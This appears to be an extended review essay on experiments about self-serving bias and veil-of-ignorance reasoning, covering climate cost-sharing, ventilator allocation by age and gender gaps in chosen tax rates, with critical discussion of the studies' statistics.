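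Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking American and Chinese students to divide the cost of cutting emissions between two other countries, such as Germany and India. The question would still be about climate, but the students' own countries would have no stake in it. The original experiment has only a rough substitute for this test, the 97 Carnegie Mellon students who were not American citizens. The 31 of them who saw the version with named countries assigned 33.2% of the cost to China, almost exactly what both main groups assigned to Country B. We would expect this if the climate wording alone made little difference, but the group is small, and the students' own nationalities could have influenced their answers. Non-citizens who saw the disguised stories gave a somewhat higher figure, about 38%.

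Differences within each nationality also suggest bias. When the countries were named, very patriotic Americans put about 13 points more on China than other Americans did. Chinese students put about 9 points less on China when the slider started at the end that favoured China, though a principled belief about historical emissions would not depend on where a slider starts. The slider had no such effect on them in the disguised stories.

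The patriotism result also shows that a "stake" can be more than personal financial gain. A 19-year-old in Pittsburgh gains very little personally from a climate deal that favours the United States, but loyalty to her country could still lead her to support it. Hiding the names removes the effects of both loyalty and self-interest.

The choice of students also limits the conclusion. Kriss and colleagues chose them partly because students in different countries lead similar lives, and more than three quarters of each group were between 18 and 20. People whose lives differ more, such as an American retiree and a Chinese farmer, might disagree about the dam.

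The two groups of students divided the cost of the dam almost identically, even though 48% of the Chinese students said it was very important for governments to try to make everyone equally well off, compared with 21% of the Americans. This is good evidence that cultural differences had little effect on this particular judgment among these students. It doesn't show that Americans and Chinese share a general conception of fairness, and their answers about equality suggest that they don't.

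The disguise may have worked so well because the dam was new to everyone, so nobody had already read about it from one side. A student who has followed climate negotiations has heard the arguments as an American or as a Chinese citizen, much as a participant in the lawsuit experiment reads the testimony as a plaintiff. Most moral questions are unlike the dam. A woman who imagines not knowing her sex has already spent years hearing arguments about childcare and pay as a woman, and it is hard to write a version of a dilemma about old and young patients that hides which patients are old.

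### After the stake is gone

People who become biased while taking in evidence may stay biased after their stake is removed. Engel and Glöckner tested this with 149 students in Bonn, who read about an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. Half the evidence pointed towards guilt and half away from it. The researchers randomly assigned each student the role of intern for the prosecution or the defence and gave them 20 minutes to sketch an argument for their side.

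The students, who no longer had a duty to either side, then had to predict whether a German court had convicted the man. They received €12 for taking part and another €5 if they were correct. Those who had worked for the prosecution predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than those who had worked for the defence, and put the probability of guilt 16 points higher. The bias persisted in a second experiment with a larger reward.

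Engel and Glöckner could also see how the students reinterpreted the evidence. Before the case, students judged similar clues in harmless stories, such as how far to trust a bystander who was 95% sure he had seen someone bring flowers for a colleague. After working for one side, they gave less weight to clues that conflicted with that side. They didn't correct this one-sided reading even when it could only lose them money.

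Something similar may happen with judgments of fairness, which are moral views, unlike predictions about a court. Deffains, Espinosa and Thöni (2016) and Cassar and Klein, in *A Matter of Perspective* (2019), ran experiments on redistribution. Their results suggest that people who have done well at a task may remain less willing to redistribute than people who have done badly, even when they act as impartial spectators who decide between strangers and have no money of their own at stake.

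Such a carry-over could have several causes. Winners may have learned something, or think they have, about how much effort contributes to success. They may also be protecting their self-image, since a winner who compensates an unlucky stranger comes close to admitting that her own success was luck. She would then still have a stake in the decision, though not a financial one. Or winners may have adopted an interpretation that suited their position and never reconsidered it. Better information could help correct a mistaken belief about effort, but it would do less to change the view of a winner who needs to believe that she earned her place.

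It is uncertain how long the effect lasts. Engel and Glöckner cite research suggesting that distorted readings of evidence fade after a while, so a role held for an hour may have no permanent effect. But people keep having new experiences that fit their class or nationality. Real changes in income or employment are a better test than any laboratory task.

### Can people correct the bias themselves?

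Babcock and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling the lawsuit negotiators about self-serving bias, and report that it had no effect. Negotiators who had heard about the bias expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune themselves. Spamann's law students likewise kept their biased predictions after a reminder that they were now answering as neutral observers. Legal training doesn't seem to help much either. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, note that practising lawyers are also prone to self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a side.

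Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested stronger versions of this remedy in five preregistered studies, reported in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*. In the first, 688 Americans typed tongue twisters, and the researchers told each of them that they had made about twice as many errors as another participant. A "decider" then split a £1 penalty between the two. Some participants lost 25p while the more accurate typist lost 75p, an unfair split in the participants' favour. The others lost 75p, which was fair. Participants then rated the decider's moral character from 1 to 7.

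Participants given no instructions rated the unfair decider who favoured them at 4.35 and the fair decider who didn't at 3.88. Others first read an explanation of the bias and advice to judge by norms such as fairness instead of personal interest. They rated the unfair decider at 4.06 and the fair one at 4.32, a difference that could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues describe the bias as eliminated, which seems too generous because an impartial person would presumably rate the fair decider clearly higher, and these participants rated the two about the same.

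The fifth study made a cleaner comparison by having both groups judge equally bad behaviour. Its 641 participants read about people who did something wrong, such as cheating in an exam or taking bribes, and the wrongdoing either served the participant's interests or didn't. Participants rated wrongdoers who served their interests at 3.04 and the others at 2.67. The same explanation of the bias made no detectable difference, although more than 95% of those who read it had agreed that personal interest should not affect such judgments.

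Holding people accountable failed more consistently. Across three studies with 2,239 participants, Lu and colleagues asked some to justify their ratings in writing and told others to expect a recorded interview. In one of these studies, they also told some participants to base their reasons on norms of justice. None of this reduced the bias, and neither did combining accountability with education in the fifth study. Participants expected to have to explain themselves, so they had apparently understood the instructions, but they were anonymous on an online platform and had little to lose from a poor explanation. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against mild accountability than against public scrutiny, such as a judge faces when her colleagues will read her reasons.

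The failure makes sense if bias affects which reasons come to mind. Someone who must defend a judgment can look for reasons that support what she already thinks, and she will usually find some. A more promising remedy is to make people look for reasons they would otherwise miss. In the 1997 lawsuit experiment, Babcock and colleagues asked 23 further pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the settlement rate rose from 65% to 96%.

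On these figures, listing weaknesses removed 79% of the gap without hiding anyone's role. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a remaining gap anywhere from zero to about $16,600. The instructions also told participants that disputants tend to be too optimistic about what the judge will award, so some may have adjusted their guesses to match what the experimenters wanted. The effect of learning roles early shrank when Hippel and Hoeppner repeated that experiment, so this result needs a large replication too.

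Imagining the other side's point of view can backfire. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) found that it made people's judgments of fairness less self-centred, but in competitive situations it could also make them take more for themselves, because thinking about their rivals led them to expect selfishness. A negotiator who lists the flaws in her own case has less reason to think about what her opponent is planning.

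## Young and old: who should get the last ventilator

Researchers can't hide the patients' ages in a dispute about young and old, but they can ask people to imagine that they might be either patient and see whether this changes their moral judgments.

### A selfish choice, then a moral one

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, developed a two-stage procedure. One of their cases was the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. In the first stage, participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people and said whether they would want the man pushed if they cared only about themselves. Pushing him would give them a 5 in 6 chance of living, compared with 1 in 6 otherwise. In the second stage, they read the ordinary dilemma, without the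 odds, and judged whether pushing was morally acceptable. A control group read only the ordinary dilemma.

The researchers compared the groups' moral judgments to test whether a selfish choice behind a veil changes what people later think is right. Participants who had done the exercise approved of pushing more often. The exercise also made people more likely to favour the greater total benefit in a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy question about self-driving cars.

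The exercise involves arithmetic, probabilities and other people's perspectives, any of which could have changed the answers. To isolate the effect of equal chances, the researchers asked 735 participants to choose whether a self-driving car should spare its passenger or nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which gives all ten people equal weight. The comparison group imagined a 9 in 10 chance, so the passenger counted 81 times as much as any one pedestrian. Both groups did similar sums and imagined the same positions, but the veil group was afterwards more willing to have the car sacrifice its passenger.

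One weakness of this control is that reversing the odds gave people a selfish reason to protect the passenger, so the comparison group may have moved away from sacrificing the passenger while the veil group stayed where it was. People repeating their first answer would also have produced the difference. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier answer, does not explain their results, and they used several other controls in the same series.

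### Two patients and one machine

When COVID-19 threatened to leave American hospitals short of ventilators, some ethicists wanted to save the patients with the most years left to live. Roger Severino, who headed the civil rights office of the US health department, called such policies "ruthless utilitarianism". In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) applied the two-stage procedure to this dispute while the shortage still seemed likely.

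Participants read about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrives first, and staff are preparing to connect this patient when a 25-year-old arrives moments later. The ventilator would work equally well for either, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants also read that "first come, first served" doesn't discriminate by age and that giving the ventilator to the younger patient saves more years of life. They then said whether it would be morally acceptable to give it to the younger patient.

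Before answering this question, the veil group imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient. They read that if the doctor kept to the order of arrival, they would have a 50% chance of being the 65-year-old and living another 15 years, and a 50% chance of being the 25-year-old and dying. If the doctor favoured the younger patient, they would have a 50% chance of being the 65-year-old and dying, and a 50% chance of being the 25-year-old and living another 55 years. They then chose what they would want purely out of self-interest.

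In the first study, with 414 people, 66% of the veil group and 53% of the control group accepted favouring the younger patient. Only 28 participants were over 60, so the researchers examined age in a second study with 1,256 people, where 61% of the veil group and 53% of the control group accepted it overall. The table shows the second study's results by age, first for people who passed the comprehension checks and then for everyone.

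| Answer favouring the younger patient | Age 18–30 | Age 31–59 | Age 60+ | Gap, youngest to oldest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment, no exercise | 66% | 47% | 33% | 33 |
| Moral judgment after the exercise | 62% | 61% | 62% | 0 |
| Selfish choice behind the veil | 83% | 75% | 62% | 21 |
| Everyone: moral judgment, no exercise | 65% | 47% | 33% | 32 |
| Everyone: moral judgment after the exercise | 63% | 60% | 55% | 8 |
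| Everyone: selfish choice behind the veil | 82% | 71% | 58% | 24 |

The 33-point gap disappeared in Huang and colleagues' main analysis, and they conclude that the exercise completely eliminated older people's self-serving bias. But only 37 older people contributed to the veil-of-ignorance figure, so the true remaining gap could be as large as about 17 points in either direction.

The exclusions make the result even less certain. Half of the older people in the veil group failed a comprehension check, compared with 11% of the control group, who had only one dilemma to understand instead of two. The older people who remained in the veil group were therefore unusually good at following a problem about probabilities, and the control group had not gone through the same selection. Of the 37 older people excluded from the veil analysis, 18 (49%) accepted favouring the younger patient, compared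 with 92 of the 140 excluded people aged 18 to 30 (66%).

Counting everyone avoids this problem, though it includes answers from people who may have misunderstood the question. The remaining gap is then 8 points, so the exercise removed about 75% of the original one. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but the data are also compatible with a 20-point gap. A study would need nearly 600 people in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points, but this one had only 74 older people in the veil group. The evidence that the gap shrank is much better, because even with nobody excluded, the exercise moved older people's judgments significantly more than younger people's.

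### Similar judgments, different wishes

Behind the veil, younger people were still much more likely than older people to want the ventilator to go to the younger patient, but the two groups gave almost identical moral judgments a moment later. The gap closed because many young people did not approve of what they had just said they wanted. Of the 199 people aged 18 to 30 in the main veil analysis, 165 wanted the doctor to choose the younger patient but only 123 called that choice acceptable, so at least 42, about a fifth of the group, wanted it without finding it acceptable. Of the 37 older people, 23 wanted the doctor to choose the younger patient and 23 called that choice acceptable.

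People can want something for themselves and still think it wrong. A young participant might hope that the doctor would save her at 25 but object to taking a ventilator from someone whom staff are already preparing for it. The wording of the question also matters, because someone could find it acceptable to save either patient. Huang and colleagues note that people asked whether one action is "morally acceptable" aren't being asked to compare the options, and that asking which option is morally better might have given different results.

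The difference between the age groups' preferences is harder to explain. If people care only about how long they live, attitudes to risk can't account for it. Under either rule, participants have a 50% chance of living to 80. Otherwise, they die at 25 if the doctor follows the order of arrival, and at 65 if the doctor favours the younger patient. Both cautious and reckless people should therefore prefer favouring the younger patient, yet 38% of the older participants did not choose it.

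Some older participants may have ignored the instruction to be selfish and given the answer they thought was fair. Others may have found it hard to imagine being 25 again, so losing 15 years at 65 felt more real to them than losing 55 years at 25. Participants in the lawsuit experiment really didn't know which side they would represent, whereas a 70-year-old who imagines an even chance of being 25 still knows that she is 70.

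We can't use these selfish choices to calculate what share of the gap the veil removed, because Huang and colleagues didn't ask people what they would want if they knew which patient they were. But the choices do show that two age groups can reach the same verdict even though age still affects how they respond to the veil.

### Whether the exercise favours one answer

Harsanyi argued that a selfish chooser with equal odds of being anyone will choose the highest average utility. Critics can therefore object that the exercise leads people to a utilitarian answer by arithmetic. Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022), in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their veil experiments support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its outcomes. Their argument would be circular if the exercise assumed consequentialism from the start.

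The case for favouring the younger patient does not require equal odds. If p is the chance of being the older patient, a chooser can expect 15p further years of life under first come, first served, and 55(1 − p) if the doctor favours the younger patient. At even odds, that is 7.5 years against 27.5. First come, first served gives more expected years only if p is above 55/70, or about 79%. Maximin, which uses no probabilities, also favours the younger patient if people compare whole lives, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65.

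The instruction to be selfish is a more serious problem. A person who thinks only about her own survival has no reason to care who arrived first, or whether a hospital insults older people by ranking them lower. She can choose only by years of life, but the public dispute was about whether years of life should decide. Huang and colleagues can reply that participants were free to bring back their other principles in the second stage, as the young people who rejected what they had wanted evidently did. Still, the exercise draws attention to one side's reasons just before people judge. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in newborn intensive care, notes that Rawls did not apply his veil to health care and that philosophers disagree about which policy people would choose behind it.

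Two accounts of what the exercise did fit the results by age. On the first, young people already judged impartially, bias grew with age, and the exercise removed it. On the second, young and old favoured their own age equally, and the exercise removed this bias but also pushed everyone towards saving more years of life. If the bias is b and the push is u, the second account implies that older people's acceptance should rise by u + b and younger people's should change by u − b. The actual changes were +29 and −4 points, so u is about 13 and b about 17. People aged 31 to 59, whose age on average favours neither patient, should then move by u, and they moved by 13 points. The first account also fits this result if middle-aged people already identify somewhat with the older patient.

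A case where saving more life means favouring the old could distinguish between the two accounts. Huang and colleagues mention that older people may have the stronger utilitarian claim to some vaccines because the diseases they prevent are more dangerous to the old. If the exercise mainly removes bias, young people should be the ones who change their minds about such a vaccine.

The ventilator case is also ambiguous because the older patient always arrives first. An older participant who defends the order of arrival may be protecting people her own age, or she may care more about rules and queues, as the surveys of moral values by age might lead one to expect. Reversing the order of arrival would help distinguish these motives, because someone who cares about queues would then support the younger patient, while someone protecting her age group would support the older one.

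Giving people a third option makes them look less utilitarian. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) asked 239 Italians about a self-driving car with one passenger and three pedestrians in or near its path. One option gave the pedestrians a 99% chance of survival and the passenger 1%. Another protected the passenger and one pedestrian by endangering the other two. A third, maximin option gave everyone at least a 38% chance but reduced average survival from about 75% under the first option to 52%.

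When participants saw only four unlabelled chances of survival, 64% chose the option that saved the most people and 33% chose maximin. Once they knew which chance belonged to the passenger, but not who they would be, 52% chose to save the most people and 42% chose maximin. A second study of 76 people varied the order of the questions, and maximin was the most popular choice in both versions, at 51% and 57%. People who choose maximin are still judging by outcomes, so these results count more against the claim that impartial people are utilitarians than against consequentialism. They don't undermine the ventilator result, because maximin also favours the younger patient there.

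Some evidence counts against the objection that the exercise merely appeals to selfishness. When Martin and colleagues removed both the instruction to be selfish and the selfish advantage of swerving, participants still tended to favour saving more people. But a utilitarian answer is not by itself a sign of impartiality. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, people more willing to sacrifice one person for several did not hold more impartial views about, for example, giving money to save strangers. The shrinking gap between age groups is therefore better evidence of impartiality than the overall rise in utilitarian answers.

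### Whether the second answer just follows the first

Someone who has just said she wants the younger patient to have the ventilator may feel inconsistent if she then calls that choice wrong. The control group had given no earlier answer to stay consistent with, so a wish for consistency could make the groups differ without any impartial reasoning.

So many young participants rejected what they had wanted earlier that people clearly don't just repeat themselves, but they could still have felt some pressure to be consistent. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* offers a better comparison because both groups had made an earlier choice. In its first three studies, participants who had chosen behind a veil were more likely to keep their choice when it stopped benefiting them than those who had chosen without one. There was no such difference in the fourth study.

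Participants might also give the answer they think the researchers want. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a test in which 752 Americans answered a moral dilemma about animal experiments. Some were encouraged towards one answer, some towards the other, and the rest towards neither, which made no detectable difference. These participants came from Prolific, the website Huang and colleagues also used, so the result is relevant to their study. But wanting to please a researcher is a different motive from wanting to be consistent with oneself.

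The veil exercise is less likely to have worked only by making people spend longer on the problem. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Reflection alone might therefore have strengthened support for first come, first served.

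The effect of the exercise may not last when people have a direct personal stake. After answering twice from behind a veil, Bruno and colleagues' participants learned whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. The option that saved the most people would protect the pedestrians and almost certainly kill the passenger. Once they knew their roles, 72% of the pedestrians supported it, but only 28% of the passengers did. Huang and colleagues' participants judged a case about two strangers, even if one was close to their own age. An older person who has reasoned behind a veil may therefore judge more impartially when a stranger needs the ventilator, but still want it for herself when she needs it.

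No outside team appears to have repeated the ventilator study. Huang and colleagues' second study replicated the overall effect of the exercise, as their preregistration predicted, but the result for older people rests on that study alone. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reviews related experiments in which people made decisions either before or after learning their role. Several found a difference, while others found mixed effects or none. In those that found a difference, people who didn't know their role tended to be more generous. The paper attributes this to a Kantian concern, a wish to act as one would want everyone to act, which uncertainty about roles may trigger. If so, a veil of ignorance could change people's judgments even if they don't work out which rule is best for themselves.

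UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment in which stating moral views behind a veil of ignorance made people's choices less selfish but more polarized, because some people valued equality and others efficiency.

### A position that everyone passes through

Age may be the easiest social position to set aside, because most people who are 25 will eventually be 65. Suppose everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing the last ventilator at 25 and the same chance at 65, each time in competition with someone of the other age. If the ventilator goes to whoever arrives first, and either patient is equally likely to do so, the average person loses about 13 days of life. If doctors always favour the younger patient, the average loss is between five and six days. A person who thinks about her whole life can therefore prefer that doctors favour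 the younger patient, without pretending not to know her own age.

Most people can't make that argument in disputes about sex or nationality. A woman who loses under a rule that favours men has usually never benefited from it as a man. Older people also remember being 25, which may have made it easier for them to take the imagined position seriously. But the large gap in their selfish choices suggests that remembering didn't help everyone.

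Even for age, the argument works only if the policy lasts. A person who was 65 in 2020 had not spent her youth under a policy that would have given her priority for a ventilator. If hospitals adopted the policy for one pandemic and then dropped it, she would get lower priority without ever having had its protection, while today's 25-year-olds would be protected now and not get lower priority when they are old. Her objection could be about unequal treatment over a lifetime, which a veil of ignorance with only two people and one ventilator leaves out.

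## Women and men: choosing a tax rate before knowing one's income

Hiding people's positions reduced disagreement over the lawsuit, the climate agreement and the ventilator, but it can increase disagreement over taxes. In *Overconfidence and gender gaps in redistributive preferences*, Buser, Grimalda and colleagues (2020) analysed experiments with about 1,560 students in the United States, Italy, Germany and Norway. When income depended on a task and the students didn't yet know how they would do, women chose clearly higher taxes than men. Once they knew their incomes, women and men of the same rank chose about the same taxes.

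### Three positions and three sources of income

The students took part in groups of 21 and faced an unequal set of starting incomes. Each chose a tax rate between 0% and 100%, and at the end the experimenters applied one randomly selected person's choice to the group and divided the revenue equally. Someone who starts with income y in a group with average income m therefore ends up with

final income = (1 − t) × y + t × m

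where t is the tax rate. At Brown University in Providence, which supplied just over half of the data, incomes ran from $0.11 to $100 in proportion to the American income distribution, with an average of $19.80. A 50% tax would leave the richest person with about $60 and the poorest with about $10. (Some Brown sessions also charged the person who set the tax, or destroyed part of the revenue.) The other seven locations used a narrower range with even steps, for example from $1.30 to $27.30 in Pullman, Washington.

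Everyone first chose a tax rate as an impartial observer, whose own pay was close to the average whatever the tax. They chose again behind a veil of ignorance, when the tax would apply to their own income but they didn't yet know that income. Finally, they learned their incomes and could revise their choice, though at Brown only 7 of the 16 sessions reached this stage.

The experimenters also varied whether differences in income depended on chance, on how rich the participant's home area was, or on performance in a task. The tasks were a general knowledge quiz and the computer game Tetris at Brown, and an intelligence test and a tedious letter-finding exercise elsewhere.

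The table gives women's average tax rate minus men's, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the standard errors. The last column compares women and men of the same rank.

| Source of income | Impartial observer | Behind the veil | Income known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 9.9 (±4.0) | 11.5 (±3.9) | −2.1 (±4.6) |
| Home area | 4.9 (±5.6) | 4.5 (±5.7) | 2.1 (±6.5) |
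| Chance | 1.9 (±5.4) | −0.1 (±5.3) | −4.2 (±6.0) |

Before knowing their own incomes, women and men both wanted a tax rate of 52% on average when chance determined incomes. When performance determined incomes, women wanted 43% and men 31%. *Gender and Redistribution* (Buser, Putterman and van der Weele, 2016), an earlier analysis, estimated this gap at 10 points. The 2020 estimate of 11.5 points replaces that figure.

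The share of the gap removed worked well enough as a measure for the climate agreement, but it can't be used here because there was no reliable gap between women and men when people knew their incomes. That comparison adjusts for rank, however. The same adjustment behind the veil lowers the gap from 11.5 to 10.3 points, which implies that the women ranked about one and a half places lower on average. Without the adjustment, comparing all women with all men might therefore still show a gap after incomes were known, because more of the women would be poor. But that gap would reflect a disagreement between rich and poor, and wouldn't explain why women and men who were equally good at the task disagreed before they knew their incomes.

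### How much the gap varied between places

The results varied a lot from city to city, which the averages don't show. In Pullman, men tended to want more redistribution than women, while in Providence and in Oxford, Mississippi, women wanted more. Men in Salerno chose higher taxes than women whether incomes came from chance or performance. In Milan, Munich and Bremen, men chose higher taxes than women when incomes came from chance, but lower taxes when incomes came from performance.

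Most of these local differences could be due to chance, since each location outside Providence contributed only about 170 to 220 choices. Buser and colleagues advise caution about their overall finding that women want more redistribution. The change between conditions is more consistent. In six of the eight locations, women's tax rates rose relative to men's when income depended on performance instead of chance. It is therefore less risky to predict that making people earn their incomes will raise women's tax rates relative to men's than to predict that women in another city will choose higher taxes than men.

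### Expecting to be rich

Participants didn't know their incomes when they chose a tax rate, but they knew that income would depend on a quiz, so they could still guess. Either before or after choosing the tax, they said where they expected to rank. Their guesses were poor, correlating at only 0.23 with actual ranks. People in the bottom half tended to overrate themselves, while people in the top half tended to underrate themselves. Men guessed higher than women at every level of performance, and on average they expected to finish 2.4 places above women who did equally well.

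A difference of 2.4 places in expected income rank can determine whether a person expects to gain or lose from a tax. In Pullman, one place was worth about $1.30, and the average income was $14.30. Suppose that a woman expects to earn $13 and a man who will do exactly as well expects about $16. A 100% tax would give everyone $14.30, so she expects to gain $1.30 and he expects to lose about $1.75. If both are selfish and indifferent to risk, she will choose the highest possible tax and he will choose none, even though neither knows their place or is trying to exploit it.

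The actual choices were less extreme. Among people with the same actual rank, expecting to rank one place higher was associated with choosing a tax rate about 2.2 points lower. A difference of 2.4 places therefore corresponds to a little over 5 points, about half of the 10.3-point gap. Buser and colleagues estimate that confidence accounts for 51% of the gap, risk aversion for 12%, and the two together for 59%, which leaves about 4 points unexplained.

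When income depended on home area, confidence and risk aversion together accounted for nearly all of the gap between women's and men's chosen tax rates, though the gap was small and may not have been real. When income depended on chance, there was nothing to be confident about, but women were still more risk-averse. From the example of two societies, we would therefore expect them to choose higher taxes than men. Their greater risk aversion seems to have raised their chosen rates relative to men's, but only by about one point. Different attitudes to risk do cause disagreement behind a veil, though only a little in this experiment.

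These shares come from statistical adjustment, because the experimenters didn't vary participants' confidence at random. The true share for confidence could be higher, because guesses were recorded only in ranges of about three places, and rough measurement usually makes a factor look less important than it is. It could also be lower, because people who dislike taxes might talk themselves into expecting a high rank, particularly at the seven locations where participants guessed their rank after choosing a tax. At Brown, participants guessed first, and confidence was more strongly associated with low taxes, by about 3 points per place compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Rationalization after the fact is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although Brown's incomes were also more unequal, which made a high rank worth more.

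### Thin and thick veils

Rawls's veil of ignorance is stricter than the one in this experiment. It also hides people's abilities and any "aversion to risk or liability to optimism or pessimism", so people behind it could not guess how well they would do in a quiz. The tax experiment left confidence and risk aversion in place, and together they account for more than half of the gap between women and men.

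The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rawls's veil "thick" and Harsanyi's "thin", because Harsanyi's hides only which person the chooser is, so she assumes equal odds of being anyone. A participant who expects to do well at Tetris gives more weight to high incomes than equal odds allow, so she chooses behind an even thinner veil. Participants had equal odds only when chance determined incomes, and in that case the gap between the tax rates women and men chose was close to zero.

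Leong (2014), in *The Prince and the Pauper*, argues that paid veil experiments test only the thin kind of veil, because they tell participants the odds. He tried to test both kinds with an unpaid questionnaire. His 195 respondents imagined being one of two identical twins separated at birth, one raised rich and the other poor, who then had a chance to swap places. Among respondents who didn't know which twin they were and weren't told the odds, 60% thought the swap fair. When they were certain of being the rich twin, 16% did, and when they were certain of being the poor one, 72% did.

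Leong also told respondents their probability of being the rich twin and asked how to divide that twin's $1 million. When the probability was 20%, 65% favoured an equal split and 24% favoured leaving the rich twin with $800,000. When it was 80%, only 24% favoured an equal split and 55% favoured leaving $800,000. In the tax experiment, high self-confidence may have a similar effect by leading people to believe they are more likely than not to be rich.

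The questionnaire can't show how a thick veil affects these divisions, because Leong asked about the swap without giving probabilities and asked about the money only with probabilities given. He also did not record respondents' gender. He suggests that this should make little difference, since gender has no place in Rawls's original position. That confuses Rawls's imaginary choosers with the real people who answer questionnaires, whose gender may well influence how likely they think they are to end up rich.

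Rawls distinguished the imaginary choosers in his theory from real people who try to reason as they do. He expected real people to be influenced by their own inclinations and thought it would be difficult for them to correct for this, but he held that this has no bearing on what the imaginary choosers would decide. The tax experiment is therefore not evidence against his principles of justice. It is a reason not to treat real people's votes behind a laboratory veil as evidence for or against those principles, at least when the participants' own abilities help determine their eventual position.

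### Choosing for other people

Men chose tax rates 9.9 points lower than women did even as impartial observers, whose pay did not depend on rank. This suggests that expecting to be rich was not men's only reason for choosing lower taxes. Observers who were more confident about their own performance also chose lower taxes for others, by about 1.7 points for each place of expected rank, compared with 2.2 points when their own income was at stake. Confidence accounts for about 42% of the gap between female and male observers, and risk aversion for about 11%.

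Expected income can't be the direct cause of this. Buser and colleagues suggest that observers ask themselves what they would want others to choose for them. A confident observer imagines having earned a high income and would not want it taxed away, so she doesn't tax away the high incomes of strangers. If this is right, removing the observer's financial stake doesn't make her impartial in Smith's sense, because she still judges the earners by imagining herself, with her own abilities, among them.

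Another possibility is that men and women disagree about what performance entitles people to. Male observers lowered the tax from 49% to 33% when incomes depended on performance instead of chance, while female observers lowered it only from 51% to 43%. People who are proud of their abilities may also think that ability deserves a reward. If so, confidence would predict low taxes without causing them.

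Buser and colleagues object that such a disagreement, if it exists, was too weak to influence choices once people knew their incomes. But most principles would have been too weak to influence those choices. Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), who ran the Brown experiment, estimate in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* that participants put about 81% of the weight on their own income, 15% on avoiding risk to it, 3% on fairness and 1% on the group's total income. A disagreement about fairness could easily have no visible effect when people know exactly what each tax rate will cost them. On this interpretation, uncertainty revealed a disagreement between women and men that self-interest had been hiding.

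The order of the choices makes it harder to decide between these explanations. Everyone chose as an observer first, and Durante and colleagues warn that participants may have wanted to stay consistent with that choice later. If so, the gap between women and men behind the veil could partly result from the gap in their choices as observers. The later choices could not have influenced the earlier ones, because participants did not yet know how the second part would work.

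A better test would tell some participants their true rank in a practice round before they choose a tax rate for others. If self-confidence shapes what observers think is fair, men who learn that they overrated themselves should choose a higher rate for strangers. If men and women instead hold different principles about earned income, learning their rank should make little difference.

### Voting on redistribution in Zurich

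Ranehill and Weber (2022), in *Gender preference gaps and voting for redistribution*, found a similar gap with a different design. The 415 participants, students in Zurich, worked in groups of five and earned money by decoding letters into numbers over ten rounds. Before each round, everyone voted on a redistribution rate and the group adopted the median vote. The rate ranged from −1, which widened income differences, through 0, which left earnings unchanged, to 1, which gave everyone the same income.

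For half of the groups, earnings depended only on the number of correct answers. In the first round, men in these groups voted for a tax rate of −0.07 on average and women for 0.17, so men wanted slightly more inequality than the task produced and women wanted less. In the other groups, chance also affected how much each correct answer paid. There, both sexes voted for more redistribution, men for 0.11 and women for 0.26. If the gap came from women's greater risk aversion, the added risk should have widened it, but the gap was no larger.

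Women and men had performed about equally well in a trial round, but on average men placed themselves nine points higher on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). These beliefs, together with actual performance in the trial, account for 38% of the first-round gap. Without the beliefs, measures of risk aversion, generosity, concern for equality and willingness to compete account for 35%. The two sets overlap because people who expect to do well are more willing to compete, and together they account for almost 60%.

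Ranehill and Weber conclude that expectations matter more than basic preferences, but in the first round the two account for similar shares of the gap, 38% and 35%. In later rounds expectations account for about half of the gap and preferences for 22%, but by then the measure of expectations includes each person's actual rank in the previous round. Part of that half may therefore reflect a real difference in earnings, because women had fallen slightly behind men in the task by the end.

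The gap lasted through all ten rounds, although participants saw everybody's earnings after each one. In the tax experiment, the gap disappeared when people learned their incomes. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the Zurich students always voted on a round they hadn't played yet, and the comparison included women and men who ranked differently. After adjusting for preferences, beliefs and the previous round's rank, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

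The tax rates that groups adopted differed less by gender than individual votes did. Groups with a female majority set the rate about 0.10 higher than groups with a male majority. This is roughly half the difference between individual women and men, and it could be due to chance. The median vote does not depend on how far the other votes are from it, and many women and men in these groups wanted similar rates.

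### When chance assigns the roles

Women and men showed no gap when chance determined incomes, but another experiment suggests that giving everyone equal odds may not be enough to make them agree. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, Hörisch (2008) asked students in Mannheim to divide 12 units of money between two roles. The first role started with all 12 units, and each unit transferred to the second lost half its value. Transferring nothing gave 12 and 0, and transferring 8 gave 4 and 4.

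Some participants knew they had the first role. Others chose behind a veil of ignorance, before a random draw gave them either role with equal probability. For comparison, participants also faced the same gamble alone, with nobody in the other role. Caution is a reason to transfer money in both versions of the gamble, while concern for equality is a reason only when there is another person.

| Situation | Men's average transfer | Women's average transfer | Gap |
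|---|---|---|---|
| First role known | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gamble alone | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Behind the veil, with another person | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

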